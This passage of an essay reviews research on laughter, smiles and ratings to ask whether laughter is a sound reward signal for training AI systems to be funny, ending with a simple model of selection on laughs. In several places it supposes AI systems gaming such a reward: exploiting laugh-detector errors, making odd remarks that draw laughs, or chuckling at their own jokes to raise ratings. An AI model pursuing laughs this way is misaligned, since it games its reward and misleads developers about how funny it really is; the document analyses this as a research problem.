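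*Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile* (Girard, Cohn and colleagues, 2021) examined 751 smiles from 136 people who did tasks meant to cause amusement, embarrassment, fear or pain. Narrowed eyes gave some information about positive feeling, but other features of the smile already gave most of it, and its usefulness depended heavily on the situation. A broad smile pushes up the cheeks anyway, so narrowed eyes may show mainly that a smile is strong. A camera that rewards only Duchenne smiles would probably favour big smiles, including polite ones.

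The dispute extends to reading any emotion from a face. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the research, looking mainly at how often people make each expression when they have the feeling associated with it and how often they make it when they don't. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a good deal between people, situations and cultures, and that the same movement often accompanies different feelings. In their view, software can detect a smile but can't confidently infer happiness from it.

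In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), Cowen, Sauter and colleagues replied that much of this research had forced expressions into about six emotions, and that faces, voices and bodies convey far more when researchers allow for finer distinctions. For *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), Cowen, the founder of Hume AI, and his team used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. They found that particular expressions tended to appear in similar situations in different parts of the world.

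This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence about feelings, because the software learned from human raters' judgments of what each expression showed, and a video of someone smiling at a birthday party doesn't reveal whether they are enjoying it.

Amusement seems to be one of the emotions that facial expressions show more reliably. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) reports that several laboratory experiments found a close connection between amusement and smiling, whereas people often felt surprise or disgust without showing the expected expression. In the amusement experiments, the researchers had chosen the funny material and knew when people were watching it. A smile recorded by a laptop camera in someone's kitchen comes without that information, and may be for a child who has just come in.

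### Rewarding only genuine laughs

To train a detector of genuine laughs, developers would need many recordings of laughs whose causes they know. Listeners' opinions are a poor substitute. Krepsz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their listeners' majority verdicts, and it matched those verdicts 66% of the time, or 73% after they added unlabelled laughs to its training. Even a perfect score would have shown only that it agreed with listeners. They also trained and tested it on the laughs that listeners had found clear, leaving out the other 55%.

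Even those averages are uncertain. Accuracy in single runs varied from 43% to 100%. The lowest, middle and highest values are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that each test used only seven laughs. More recordings would give steadier figures, but ambiguous laughs would still be hard to classify.

Even with a moderately accurate detector of spontaneous laughs, many of the rewarded laughs can be polite. Suppose that 30 of every 100 laughs are spontaneous, and that a detector accepts 80% of these and rejects 74% of the polite ones, which is about as accurate as the acoustic model of Bryant and colleagues. It would accept 24 spontaneous laughs and 18 polite ones, so 43% of the rewarded laughs would be polite, compared with 70% without a detector. If only 10 of every 100 laughs were spontaneous, it would accept 8 spontaneous laughs and 23 polite ones, so about three-quarters of the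 rewarded laughs would be polite.

These errors would be systematic. The detector might seldom class a quiet, low-pitched laugh as spontaneous, however amused the person is, but might often accept an excitable person's polite laughs. During training, the system would learn to exploit these errors. If long, high-pitched laughs earn the reward, the system will come to favour replies that produce them, such as noisy surprises. The detector's accuracy on old recordings would then no longer be a good guide to its accuracy on new laughs.

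Information about the conversation could help interpret laughs. Perkins Booker and colleagues cite research showing that listeners struggle to interpret laughs without their social context. *Social Context Disambiguates the Interpretation of Laughter* reports that speakers are more likely to laugh first in pairs, and listeners in larger groups. But a model that reads the conversation can also miss some kinds of laughter. When Inoue and colleagues tested GPT-4o on lines after which most readers expected a laugh, it recognised 70% of those labelled as defying expectations and only 15% of those labelled "positive energy".

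Detecting spontaneous laughter by involuntary changes in breathing doesn't work for typed laughter. Typing "haha" is always deliberate, even when the reader has just laughed aloud.

A perfect voice-based detector would identify spontaneous laughs, but company causes many of those too. In 1991 two BBC cricket commentators, Jonathan Agnew and Brian Johnston, became helpless with laughter on air after Agnew made a mild sexual pun about a batsman who had failed to step over his wicket. Scott and colleagues analysed the recording. They think the joke was not very funny and suspect that the two men were soon laughing mainly because of each other. They add that strangers might well not have laughed like this. The detector would correctly classify the laughter as spontaneous, and the training program would then credit it to the pun.

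When a laugh sounds genuine, listeners may partly be hearing that the people laughing are friends. In *Recognizing affiliation in colaughter and cospeech* (Bryant, Wang and Fusaroli, 2020), 108 students listened to clips of two people and judged whether they were friends or strangers. The students were more accurate after hearing about a second of shared laughter than after hearing clips twice as long of two people talking at once. Earlier work had found that listeners more often judge friends' laughs to be spontaneous. Closeness doesn't always make laughs sound more genuine, though. In a study that Krepsz and colleagues review, laughs on the telephone sounded more natural when the other person was a friend than when it was a romantic partner.

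A filter for genuine laughs would remove some forced, polite laughs but keep much of the effect that other people's presence has on laughter. This remaining effect is a bigger problem for a joke-writing tool than for a companion chatbot.

### Whether people are polite to machines

According to the Computers Are Social Actors theory, people apply ordinary social rules to any computer that seems human in some way, so they should feel a need to be polite to it. If they felt no such need, the problem of polite laughter would largely disappear. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Moon and Carney had people work with a computer and then evaluate it. Participants evaluated the computer more kindly when it asked for the evaluation itself than when they gave the evaluation on another computer or on paper.

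That courtesy may have faded as computers became familiar. In *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers* (2023), Heyselaar repeated an early experiment behind the theory and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. She suggests that the effect may occur only with new technology. Perkins Booker and colleagues describe a rival account, in which people develop separate habits for dealing with machines as they gain experience of them.

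Perkins Booker and colleagues asked 76 students to chat for ten minutes with one of Amazon's Alexa socialbots, experimental programs designed for casual talk. Thirty-three students never laughed. The other 43 laughed 136 times in total, or about three times each. The researchers compare this with an average of 5.8 laughs per ten minutes in friendly conversations between people. The average of three leaves out the students who didn't laugh, and including them lowers it to 1.8.

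Half the laughs came after Alexa said something odd, most often a remark that didn't suit the conversation. In other cases the socialbot implied that it had a human life, for example by mentioning that it went to school. Most of the laughs lasted less than a second. Among the students who laughed, those who laughed more were not clearly more satisfied, though 43 people are too few to rule out a modest connection. Some of this laughter may have been genuine. If Amazon had trained the socialbots on it, they might well have learned to make more inappropriate remarks.

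Laughter was rarer still in recordings of 51 German children, aged 10 to 13, who gave spoken commands to Sony's robot dog Aibo. *On Laughter and Speech-Laugh, Based on Observations of Child-Robot Interaction* (Batliner, Steidl and colleagues, 2019) reports that 16 of the children never laughed and that laughter took up 145 seconds of almost nine hours of speech, or 0.4%. The share was about 6–15% in some recorded meetings between adults.

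The robot was only one of several differences between these settings. The adults were more or less familiar with each other, while the children had tasks to complete in front of a supervisor they didn't know. The researchers had also arranged for the robot to disobey. To measure the robot's effect, they would have needed a comparison group of children doing the same tasks with a person.

The children's few laughs were also weak evidence of whether they had a good time. In a questionnaire afterwards, every child reported having had a lot of fun, but some had looked bored towards the end, so the answers may have been partly polite. Many of the laughs were not clearly directed at the robot. Batliner and colleagues classify 54% of the turns containing laughter as outside the interaction with Aibo. These turns include comments to the supervisor, but also laughs that stood alone, some of which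 could have been reactions to what the robot did.

Robots can also make people uncomfortable. Perkins Booker and colleagues describe how Tahon and Devillers recorded people with Nao, a small humanoid robot that told jokes and tried to guess the emotions people acted out. The recordings contained 140 positive laughs and 117 negative ones. In another experiment with Nao, people gave embarrassed laughs much more often when they repeated a tongue twister with the robot than when they watched videos. Their embarrassment suggests that they felt observed, though possibly by the researchers rather than the robot.

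We can't tell from these laugh counts how many laughs were polite, because the researchers didn't ask people whether they were amused each time they laughed. The students also talked to Alexa in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the socialbots never laughed. A more fluent chatbot makes fewer blunders to laugh at and, if it has a voice, can laugh along. People may then treat it more like company and might laugh politely, which they seldom did with clumsier machines.

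## How other people's laughter changes laughs and ratings

Contagion is laughing or smiling because someone else does. Theatres have long exploited it. According to *Canned Emotions* (Baranowski, Teichmann and Hecht, 2017), some members of ancient Greek and Roman audiences took money to laugh at set points in a comedy, and European playhouses later hired *rieurs* to laugh loudly at the jokes. Radio and television turned to adding recorded laughter, called laugh tracks, to programmes. The main American supplier in the 1950s was Charlie Douglass, a technical director in early television. He reportedly took the laughs for his "Laff Box" from a concert by the mime Marcel Marceau, according to *The Language of Laughter* (Lieberman, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2009).

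Contagious laughter, like polite laughter, can raise a laugh count even when the jokes are no better. Unlike politeness, contagion may also make people find a joke funnier. If so, designers can't remove the influence of other people's laughter by asking for ratings instead of counting laughs.

### Laughter without a joke

In 1992 Provine tested whether laughter alone can make people laugh. According to Mental Floss, he brought his class a laugh box, a device that plays recorded laughter at the push of a button, and asked his students to note whether they laughed. Nearly half did at first, but the effect faded as he repeated the recording.

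The sound may not be the only reason the students laughed. A professor playing with a cackling toy is a little funny, at least the first time, and students in a classroom can catch laughs from each other. De Weck, Perriard and colleagues (2022), in *Hearing Someone Laugh and Seeing Someone Yawn*, point out that contagion usually occurs in a social situation, which makes it hard to tell how much the laugh itself contributes. They therefore tested people alone, and found that laughter spreads mainly through hearing and yawning mainly through sight.

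Scott and colleagues report that laughter spreads far more readily between acquaintances than between strangers. Babies don't catch laughter at all, which suggests that people learn to do it. Chimpanzees laugh in response to another chimpanzee's laughter, but apparently only while the two are physically playing together. Adults often don't realise that they have caught a laugh from someone else and may credit the joke, so asking them why they laughed is not a reliable way to detect contagion.

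Joining in can also be deliberate. The psychologist Ceci Qing Cai told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that when she is out with friends, she times her laughs to match theirs to show that she understands what is going on. *Mapping the differential impact of spontaneous and conversational laughter* (Cai, Lavan and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which autistic children were less likely than their peers to join in other people's laughter, and enjoyed cartoons less with a laugh track than without one.

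### Laughter added to bad jokes

Cai, Chen, White and Scott (2019) tested whether adding laughter to a joke changes how funny people rate it. A professional comedian recorded 40 deliberately weak jokes, such as "What's orange and sounds like a parrot? A carrot!" According to Smithsonian Magazine, 20 students first rated the jokes without laughter, and the average ratings ranged from 1.5 to 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 7. Weak jokes suited the test because their ratings had room to rise.

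A different group of 72 adults, 24 of them autistic, then rated the same jokes with laughter added. Half the jokes came with short spontaneous laughs and half with posed ones, according to Scimex's *Laugh tracks make 'dad jokes' funnier*. Both kinds were associated with higher ratings than the students had given, and spontaneous laughs with the highest. The pattern was the same for autistic and non-autistic listeners.

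Press reports disagree about the size of the increase. Smithsonian Magazine reports 10% for posed laughs and 15–20% for spontaneous ones, while The Loh Down on Science's *Chuckle Tracks* reports 5% and 13%. Percentages are a poor unit here because the scale starts at 1. A rise from 2.0 to 2.2 is 10% of the original rating but only about 3% of the scale's range. If the reported figures are shares of the original ratings, every increase is less than one point.

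None of the 72 adults rated the jokes without laughter, so the claim that laughter raised the ratings rests on a comparison with 20 students who did. Those students may have been harder to please, and none of them were autistic. Autistic adults rated the jokes higher in general, so the experiment can't show how much laughter raised their ratings. The comparison between posed and spontaneous laughs is more reliable because the same people heard both.

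That difference is small, at least in the group's later experiment. Cai and Lavan's team scanned the brains of 48 adults while they listened to funny words spoken by a comedian, then asked them to rate the words. Words followed by spontaneous laughter averaged 3.34 out of 7, and those followed by deliberate laughter averaged 3.27. Another 58 people had rated the same recordings without laughter, and their average was 3.31, so there is no sign that laughter made the words funnier overall. However, the 48 adults had already heard every word once in the scanner, and a funny word is probably less funny the second time.

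### When laughs rise and ratings don't

Baranowski and colleagues credit Smyth and Fuller (1972) with the first experiment designed to test laugh tracks. People who heard recorded jokes with a laugh track laughed more, laughed longer and rated the jokes funnier than people who heard them without one. Chapman (1973) also found an increase in laughing, but no significant increase in ratings. He suggested that people can separate their emotional reaction to a joke from their judgement of how funny it is. He may be right, but an experiment can also miss a real difference because it has too few participants or too coarse a rating scale.

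Fuller and Sheehy-Skeffington (1974), in *Effects of Group Laughter on Responses to Humourous Material*, tested whether hearing other people laugh makes a person more likely to show amusement openly. They dubbed group laughter onto strong and weak material. Open amusement and high ratings became more frequent with both, so the laughter may have changed more than people's willingness to show what they felt. In Martin and Gray (1996), *The effects of audience laughter on men's and women's responses to humor*, 40 people listened individually to a radio comedy, with or without audience laughter, while a hidden camera recorded them. Lieberman and colleagues list this study among experiments in which recorded laughter affected both behaviour and ratings.

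The effect of other people's laughter seems to depend on how good the material is, though the experiments disagree about how. Baranowski and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nosanchuk and Lightstone (1974) played funny anecdotes along with laughter that seemed to come from other students over an intercom. The laughter helped the weaker anecdotes but not the stronger ones. Baranowski's team found something similar with film clips. Thirty psychology students each watched 27 clips alone, taken from comedies, scary films and emotionally neutral scenes. The researchers added recorded laughter to a third of each kind and recorded screams to another third.

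Adding laughter to the clips raised the students' amusement by 0.46 standard deviations on average. The increase was largest for the neutral and scary clips, and there was almost none for the comedies. Some of the effect may not be contagion, since a burst of laughter just after a ghost appears is odd enough to be funny in itself. The editing may also have made the comedies less funny, because the films had no pauses for an audience and inserting eight to ten one-second laughs per clip sometimes produced abrupt cuts.

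Lieberman and colleagues avoided this problem because of a manufacturing error. A DVD set of *The Andy Griffith Show*, a 1960s American sitcom, was released without its laugh track, and a corrected set followed. The researchers therefore had professional versions of the same episodes that differed only in the laughter. They showed each of 114 students one of four episodes, with or without the laugh track. Average ratings of funniness and enjoyment were about the same either way.

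The laugh track did seem to lower the ratings of one episode, *Black Day for Mayberry*, which was also the one viewers found funniest. Lieberman and colleagues attribute this to its more complex story and larger share of satire, and suggest that a laugh track may slightly help simpler episodes. The evidence for either idea is weak. Each version of each episode had only about 14 viewers, the laugh track's effect differed significantly between episodes on only one of the three main measures, and the researchers looked for an explanation after seeing the result. The students also watched in groups of two to five, and recorded laughter may add little when people already have live company.

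### Who seems to be laughing

People respond differently to laughter depending on who they think is laughing, which suggests that contagion isn't a simple reflex. In *It's not funny if they're laughing*, Platow, Haslam and colleagues (2005) led some listeners to believe that a laughing audience belonged to their own group, students at their university, and others to believe that it consisted of outsiders. Listeners laughed and smiled more, laughed for longer and rated the material more favourably when they thought the laughter came from their own group. Laughter from supposed outsiders had no such effect.

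Lieberman and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that other people's laughter affects laughing but not perceived funniness, but Platow's team also reported an effect on ratings. Lieberman and colleagues also list a 2001 study by Devereux and Ginsburg on both sides of the question. The experiments therefore can't be sorted cleanly into those that found an effect on ratings and those that didn't.

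In an experiment by Lawson and colleagues (1998), which Baranowski's team reviews, laughter influenced people's ratings less when the researchers said it was pre-recorded than when they said it was live.

Live laughter may have a stronger effect than any recording. In a second experiment, Baranowski and colleagues seated each participant between two actors posing as participants. The actors had trained for four hours to laugh, show fear or sit quietly at the same points in the clips. Participants were 0.79 standard deviations more amused when the actors laughed than when they sat quietly. This time the laughter also made the comedies more amusing, by 0.63 standard deviations, and participants liked the films more.

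However, some of the difference may come from silence lowering people's amusement. When two people sit through a comedy without reacting, their silence suggests that the film isn't funny. The absence of a laugh track doesn't suggest this, so it is a more neutral comparison.

The same doubt applies to *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies* (Mitschke, Ziereis and colleagues, 2025), in which 41 people heard jokes, each followed by a three-second video of someone either laughing or keeping a neutral face. When participants were free to react, they gave jokes followed by laughter an average of 2.41 on a five-point scale and jokes followed by a neutral face 2.07. In two other experiments by the same team, people who heard jokes from the same set without video gave average ratings of 2.27 and 2.01. Neutral faces don't seem to have lowered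 the ratings much, although this comparison is between different groups of people.

### Why ratings might rise

One explanation is that people treat others' laughter as evidence that a joke is funny. Someone unsure whether a pun is any good might rate it higher after hearing other people laugh. This would account for the findings of Lawson's team, since a live audience is reacting to the joke, while a technician can insert recorded laughter anywhere. It would also explain the advantage of spontaneous laughs, which are better evidence of amusement than posed ones. Platow's result would fit too if students trust fellow students' taste more than outsiders'. People should rely on this evidence most when they are unsure, which may be why weak material sometimes gains more.

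People may also feel freer to laugh when they hear others laughing. Sophie Scott, who worked on the 2019 experiment, says in remarks quoted by Smithsonian Magazine that people learn from laughter both that a joke is funny and "that it's OK to laugh". A mourner who is amused by a remark at a funeral may hold back until someone else laughs. This permission would increase laughing without changing anyone's opinion of the joke, as in Chapman's experiment. It is a less convincing explanation for higher ratings from people who listen alone and only have to choose a number.

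People may also change their ratings to agree with others. In their third experiment, Baranowski and colleagues had 20 participants rate clips aloud after three actors had done so. The actors sometimes contradicted the ratings of earlier viewers. When the actors called the funnier comedy clips unfunny, participants rated them 2.2 points lower than earlier viewers had, on a scale from 0 to 8. When the actors praised the less funny clips, participants rated them 2.0 points higher. Earlier viewers had rated the funnier clips about 4.5 on average and the less funny ones about 3.2, so shifts of this size would reverse their order.

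Hearing three numbers is unlikely to have changed people's amusement that much. Some participants probably gave ratings they thought would fit in. But they had to announce their ratings to the group, while participants in most laugh-track experiments were under no such pressure. The result shows how far conformity can move a rating, but it is weak evidence of how much of laughter's effect conformity explains.

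The remaining possibility is that people actually enjoy a joke more when others laugh. Scott and colleagues cite research showing that people enjoy fun activities more in company. The film clips offer some support, since participants liked them more when the actors laughed, but recorded laughter did not have this effect.

In Mitschke and colleagues' experiment, participants were told to suppress their reactions to half the jokes. Other people's laughter still raised their ratings of these jokes. Those followed by laughter averaged 2.25 and those followed by a neutral face 1.93, almost the same difference as when people could react freely. This counts against the explanation that people notice themselves laughing and conclude that the joke must be good. However, the suppression was imperfect, as participants still began to smile on 14% of these trials after seeing laughter and on 8% after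 seeing a neutral face.

These explanations are compatible, and ratings alone can't separate them. Someone in a comedy club may trust the crowd's judgement, feel free to laugh, have a better time, and want to fit in, all during the same joke.

If the added enjoyment is real, "inflated" may be the wrong word for ratings given in company, because it implies that the rating a person would give alone is the true one. A playwright has no reason to think so, because people will see the play in a full theatre, and a solitary reader's rating could underestimate how funny they will find it. A solitary rating is the better guide for a chatbot whose users read its jokes alone. The choice also depends on whether being funny means causing amusement or meriting it. A joke can be funnier in one room than in another on the first view, while on the second the audience may change people's response without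 changing how funny the joke is.

### Why a rating doesn't remove the audience

Ratings seem less sensitive to company than laughs are, so a designer who distrusts laughs might ask testers to rate each joke instead. The preschool children studied by Addyman and colleagues laughed much more in company, but company had no clear effect on their ratings. In Mitschke's experiment, laughter raised ratings by only a third of a point.

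A third of a point can still change which joke is rated higher. Suppose testers, when alone, rate one joke 2.2 and another 2.4. If someone's laughter follows the first joke and raises its rating by 0.3, it ranks above the second. These errors would mostly cancel out over many tests if laughter followed good and bad jokes at random.

They won't cancel out if some kinds of joke reliably draw louder laughs. For example, a feeble pun might get an audible "ha" while a better dry joke gets only a smile. When testers hear jokes together, the pun produces more laughter, and hearing that laughter may raise everyone's rating of it. The ratings would then share the bias that the designer was trying to avoid. If weak jokes also gain more from laughter than strong ones, as they did in some of the experiments, ratings given in a group will understate the difference between weak and strong jokes.

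A system can also supply the laughter itself, as when a voice assistant chuckles after its own jokes. If the chuckle raises ratings, as adding "Haha!" raised the score from a simulated audience, a reward based on those ratings could reinforce the chuckling.

### How much an audience's laughs reveal

Because laughter is contagious, the laughs of one audience are also not independent observations. If 25 people in a room of 50 laugh, some are laughing at the joke and others because their neighbours did. Those 25 laughs are weaker evidence about the joke than 25 laughs from 50 people who each heard it alone.

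Statisticians have a standard way to estimate the loss. Let n be the number of people in the audience, and let ρ be the correlation between the reactions of any two of them to the same joke, beyond what the joke itself explains. The audience is worth about as much as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

people reacting independently. If ρ is 0 the answer is n, and if ρ is 1 the whole audience counts as one person. With 50 people and a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 50 / 10.8, or between four and five people. Making the audience larger hardly helps, since at this correlation no single audience can be worth more than five. Ten separate audiences of five would be worth about 28 people, although the number of listeners is still 50.

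The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. The real correlation probably varies with the room, the joke and how well people know each other, and it could be large. For example, if each of 50 strangers has a 2% chance of laughing at a joke unprompted, and a single laugh makes half the room laugh, the joke has a 64% chance of getting a big laugh and otherwise gets silence. A joke that is twice as likely to make each person laugh unprompted has an 87% chance of the same big laugh. On a single evening, the two jokes will often sound equally successful, and sometimes the worse one will do better.

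The problem affects ratings too. Lieberman and colleagues analysed their 114 students as independent observations, although the students had watched in groups. If members of a group influenced each other, the study contained less information than its size suggests, and the evidence that the laugh track harmed *Black Day for Mayberry* is even weaker.

Most chatbot users are alone when they type "haha", so their reactions are less likely to depend on each other than reactions in a group chat. If an assistant makes a joke in a group and one person types "haha", the next four people to do so may be laughing at the joke, responding to the others' laughter or trying not to seem cold. A training program that adds up reactions would record five successes where there may have been only one. It would also tend to favour jokes told in large, lively groups over equally good jokes told to one person.

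## Whether laughter is a valid measure of funniness

A construct is an abstract thing that researchers want to measure, such as anxiety or funniness, and a measure has construct validity if it reflects the construct it is meant to measure. A measure can be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, and still lack construct validity. For example, a bathroom scale that responds to height instead of weight would show the same number each time the same person stepped on it, but it would be useless for weighing people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, and explains that psychologists care about it because their instruments, such as survey questions, are often noisy and vague.

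Collecting more laughs makes a laugh count more reliable but not more valid as a measure of funniness, because politeness and the presence of other people still affect laughter in a larger sample.

### What a laugh count measures

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out the kinds of evidence that bear on validity. A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct, not just a part that is easy to count. It has criterion validity if it agrees with an outside standard. Convergent evidence shows that it rises and falls with measures of related things, and discriminant evidence shows that it does not follow measures of unrelated things.

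Laughs and smiles may measure some kinds of humour better than others. In experiments that Reisenzein and colleagues review, a single joke made 57% of people smile on average, while an unexpected funny event made 90% smile or laugh. When an experimenter clowned, every participant showed a Duchenne smile, which uses both the mouth and eye muscles. These were separate experiments that scored faces differently, and some of the jokes may have been weak. Still, a reward based on facial expressions could favour clowning over wit even if people found both equally funny.

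People's smiles and laughter match their own ratings of funniness fairly well. Reisenzein and colleagues found seven studies that compared a person's smiles or laughs with the same person's ratings of amusement or funniness. The average correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.73, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correlations between people were weaker, from 0.32 to 0.57, so someone who smiles more than her neighbour during a comedy is not necessarily more amused. In *Will the real relationship between facial expression and affective experience please stand up*, Ruch (2005) examined how much such correlations depend on the way they are calculated. He showed 30 jokes and cartoons to women who had drunk no alcohol, a little or a lot, and correlated their ratings with their behaviour in five ways.

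Comparisons within one person matter most for a reward signal, because training should compare replies, not users. Mitschke and colleagues made such comparisons in two experiments where people listened to jokes by themselves. Jokes that people gave the top rating produced more activity in the smiling muscles than jokes they gave the bottom rating. The estimated difference was about 1.5 standard deviations in one experiment and 2.6 in the other.

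AI researchers often omit this kind of check. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of tests for language models, found that 160 papers compared their results with those of other tests of similar phenomena and 294 did not.

Laughter does worse on discriminant evidence. A measure of funniness should not rise just because people are in company, but laughter does. In two experiments with adults that Addyman and colleagues review, people laughed more in company although they rated the material no funnier. Mitschke's team also found that people listening alone smiled less when asked to hide their reactions, but rated the jokes almost the same, at 2.25 out of 5 compared with 2.27 in one experiment.

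The company people are in affects how much they laugh, which is a source of error only if laughter is being used to measure funniness. For a psychologist studying friendship, this effect is the useful part of the signal. People catch laughter more readily from acquaintances, and listeners can often recognise friends by their shared laughter. A laugh count might therefore be a good measure of closeness even though it measures funniness poorly.

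Closeness also needs a definition. In an experiment Dunbar describes, 50 people, most of them strangers, watched either comedy or other material in groups. They rated how close they felt to the others by choosing one of seven pairs of circles, which ranged from separate to almost completely overlapping. Those who had watched comedy felt closer afterwards, but they didn't give more money to the person beside them. The experiment in Vienna found no such increase in closeness. But both experiments tested whether comedy brings people together, whereas using laughter to measure closeness requires only that close people laugh more, for whatever reason.

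### Causing amusement and meriting it

Ratings have served as the standard for funniness so far, but a rating may record only how amused someone was at the time. D'Arms (2014), in *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing*, describes a man who is genuinely amused by a story his attractive date tells him. The next day he retells it to a friend and realises that neither the story nor his date's delivery was very funny. He had wanted to connect with her and had gone along with her amusement. D'Arms also describes the reverse case, in which someone isn't amused by an excellent joke because he detests the person telling it.

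One view is that being funny means causing amusement, which implies that the date's story was funny that evening but no longer funny the next day. Under dispositionalism, a more careful version of this view, a joke is funny if it tends to amuse suitable people in suitable conditions. A dispositionalist can say that a romantic evening is not a suitable condition for judging stories.

D'Arms and the philosopher Daniel Jacobson hold instead that being funny means meriting amusement. They treat the disgusting and the fearsome in the same way, according to *Rational Sentimentalism* (Olson, 2023), a review of their book of the same name. A harmless spider may frighten people without being fearsome, because fear doesn't fit it. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, to call something funny is to endorse amusement at it, "not to report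 or predict it". On this view, it makes sense to say "I laughed, but it wasn't funny".

The view requires separating reasons that bear on funniness from other reasons to be amused or not. Enjoying the date's story made the evening go better, which was a good reason to be amused but didn't make the story any funnier. There can also be moral reasons not to be amused by a racist joke, but D'Arms and Jacobson think the joke may still be funny. They use the term "moralistic fallacy" for concluding that a joke isn't funny because it would be wrong to be amused by it.

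Olson objects that rational sentimentalists leave unclear what it is for amusement to fit a joke and how anyone could know that it does. In *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, Berker (2025) challenges their claim that nobody can say what makes amusement fitting without referring to human responses. If Berker is right, designers might in principle be able to score jokes by their features alone, without an audience. That would help them a great deal, but they would need a theory of humour detailed enough to apply.

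These views have different consequences for a reward. On the simple causal view, the reward is wrong only when people laugh without being amused or are amused without laughing. Both are common. The philosopher Berys Gaut points out that laughter can express anxiety, derision or embarrassment, or nothing at all when nitrous oxide produces it. He also imagines Joe, who is unintentionally funny but has a fragile ego. It may be fine to be amused by Joe but wrong to laugh at him, so counting laughs would miss a kind person's amusement. But if a chatbot's charm makes people more amused by its jokes, a designer has no reason to object on the simple causal view, because the jokes are causing more amusement.

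On the dispositional view, the designer must decide whose amusement counts and under what conditions. Laughs from a lively group chat would be poor evidence that a joke meant for people reading alone is funny.

If funniness means meriting amusement, even a perfect detector of amusement would sometimes reward the wrong jokes, such as the story the man's date told. D'Arms treats a person's sense of humour as steadier than their amusement on a given evening, and the man found his mistake by retelling the story in a different setting. So a designer can reduce this error, without settling what fittingness is, by checking whether a joke still seems funny the next day or when someone else tells it, which is better evidence of merit than the first laugh.

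### An argument against rewarding laughter

The evidence about company suggests an argument against using laughter to train a system to be funny:

1. How much people laugh depends heavily on their company.
2. The social causes of laughter are easier to produce than good jokes.
3. Training favours whichever cause is easiest to produce.
4. Therefore, training on laughter produces social pleasing and not humour.

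"Social pleasing" here means getting laughs through means such as warmth, familiarity or people's wish to be polite. The argument is plausible, but each step needs qualifying.

**Company.** The experiments leave little doubt that company affects laughter. Writers often add Provine's finding that few of the laughs he overheard followed anything humorous, but that figure doesn't show how likely a joke is to get a laugh. An invented conversation with 1,000 remarks shows how much a single laugh can still reveal about the remark before it:

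| | Laugh | No laugh | Share that get a laugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 jokes | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| 980 plain remarks | 68 | 912 | 6.9% |

Only 12 of the 80 laughs (15%) follow jokes, but a joke is about 8.6 times as likely as a plain remark to get a laugh. Someone who couldn't hear the words would estimate a 2% chance that any given remark was a joke. Hearing a laugh would raise that estimate to 15%, and hearing silence would lower it to 0.9%. A laugh is therefore informative even though most laughs follow plain remarks. Concluding otherwise ignores how rare jokes are to begin with, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

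Some laughs also carry more information than others. In *Social Context Disambiguates the Interpretation of Laughter*, people recruited online gave 9,421 ratings of 870 laughs from conversations. They thought more intense laughs had more to do with humour. However, they were strangers guessing about other people's laughs, and when Mazzocconi's team classified laughs in context, intensity did not predict what a laugh was for.

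The base-rate calculation doesn't show that laughter is a safe reward, because the 6.9% is an average over very different remarks. Suppose that 40 of the 980 plain remarks are affectionate teasing, and that 28 of those get laughs. Teasing then gets a laugh 70% of the time, more often than jokes do, and the other 940 remarks get one only 4% of the time. Training reinforces whatever gets laughs most often, so in this conversation it would reinforce teasing, even though the average plain remark rarely gets a laugh.

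Company also doesn't bias comparisons between replies if it stays the same. A person alone with a chatbot has the same company for every reply, and the high correlations in the laboratory come from experiments where company presumably didn't change from one joke to the next. Company can therefore bias the comparison only if the replies themselves differ in how companionable they are. They probably do, since one reply may ask about the user's dog and the next may not. Small social cues can affect laughter between people. In an experiment with seven- and eight-year-olds that Addyman and colleagues review, each child listened to funny material with two companions who were secretly working for the researchers. The more the companions looked at each other instead of at the child, the less the child laughed or smiled. This happened whether or not the children thought everyone was hearing the same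 thing.

Some social causes of laughter are clearly easy to produce. In Mitschke's experiment, a three-second video of someone laughing raised a joke's rating by about a third of a point. A voice assistant can easily add a chuckle to every reply, whereas a good new joke is hard to write.

Other social causes of laughter are hard to produce. Friends who laugh helplessly together may have known each other for years. In Vienna, funny material and recorded laughter did not make strangers like each other more, and 33 of the 76 students who talked to an Alexa socialbot never laughed. Jokes can also be easy to produce, since a language model can write out an old pun in a second. The premise that social cues are an easier way to get laughs than jokes is therefore most plausible for superficial cues, such as chuckles, a warm tone and affectionate teasing, and less plausible for real closeness. It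 also assumes that such cues work when they come from a machine, which experiments on human company can't establish.

### Selecting for laughs

Some simple mathematics helps with the claim that training favours the easiest cause. Let F be how funny a reply is, and S how much it encourages laughter for social reasons. Measure both in standard deviations from the average reply, and assume that they are independent. Let the amount of laughter be

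L = 0.3F + 0.6S + noise

where the noise covers everything else, such as the user's mood, and L has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Assume that every term follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The coefficients 0.3 and 0.6 are illustrative, not estimates from data. They make funniness responsible for 9% of the variance in laughter (0.3²), sociality for 36% (0.6²) and noise for the remaining 55%.

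Suppose a developer keeps the 1% of replies that got the most laughter. In a normal distribution, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The expected values of F and S among these replies are 2.67 times their correlations with L:

F: 0.3 × 2.67 ≈ 0.8

S: 0.6 × 2.67 ≈ 1.6

The typical reply selected by laughter is funnier than about 79% of all replies, but it ranks above about 95% in sociality. Selecting the top 1% by funniness would raise F by 2.67, so selecting by laughter achieves only 30% of the possible improvement.

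More data would help, but sociality (S) would still be twice as far above average as funniness (F). If the developer showed each reply to enough people to average out the noise, the top 1% would average about 1.2 in F and 2.4 in S.

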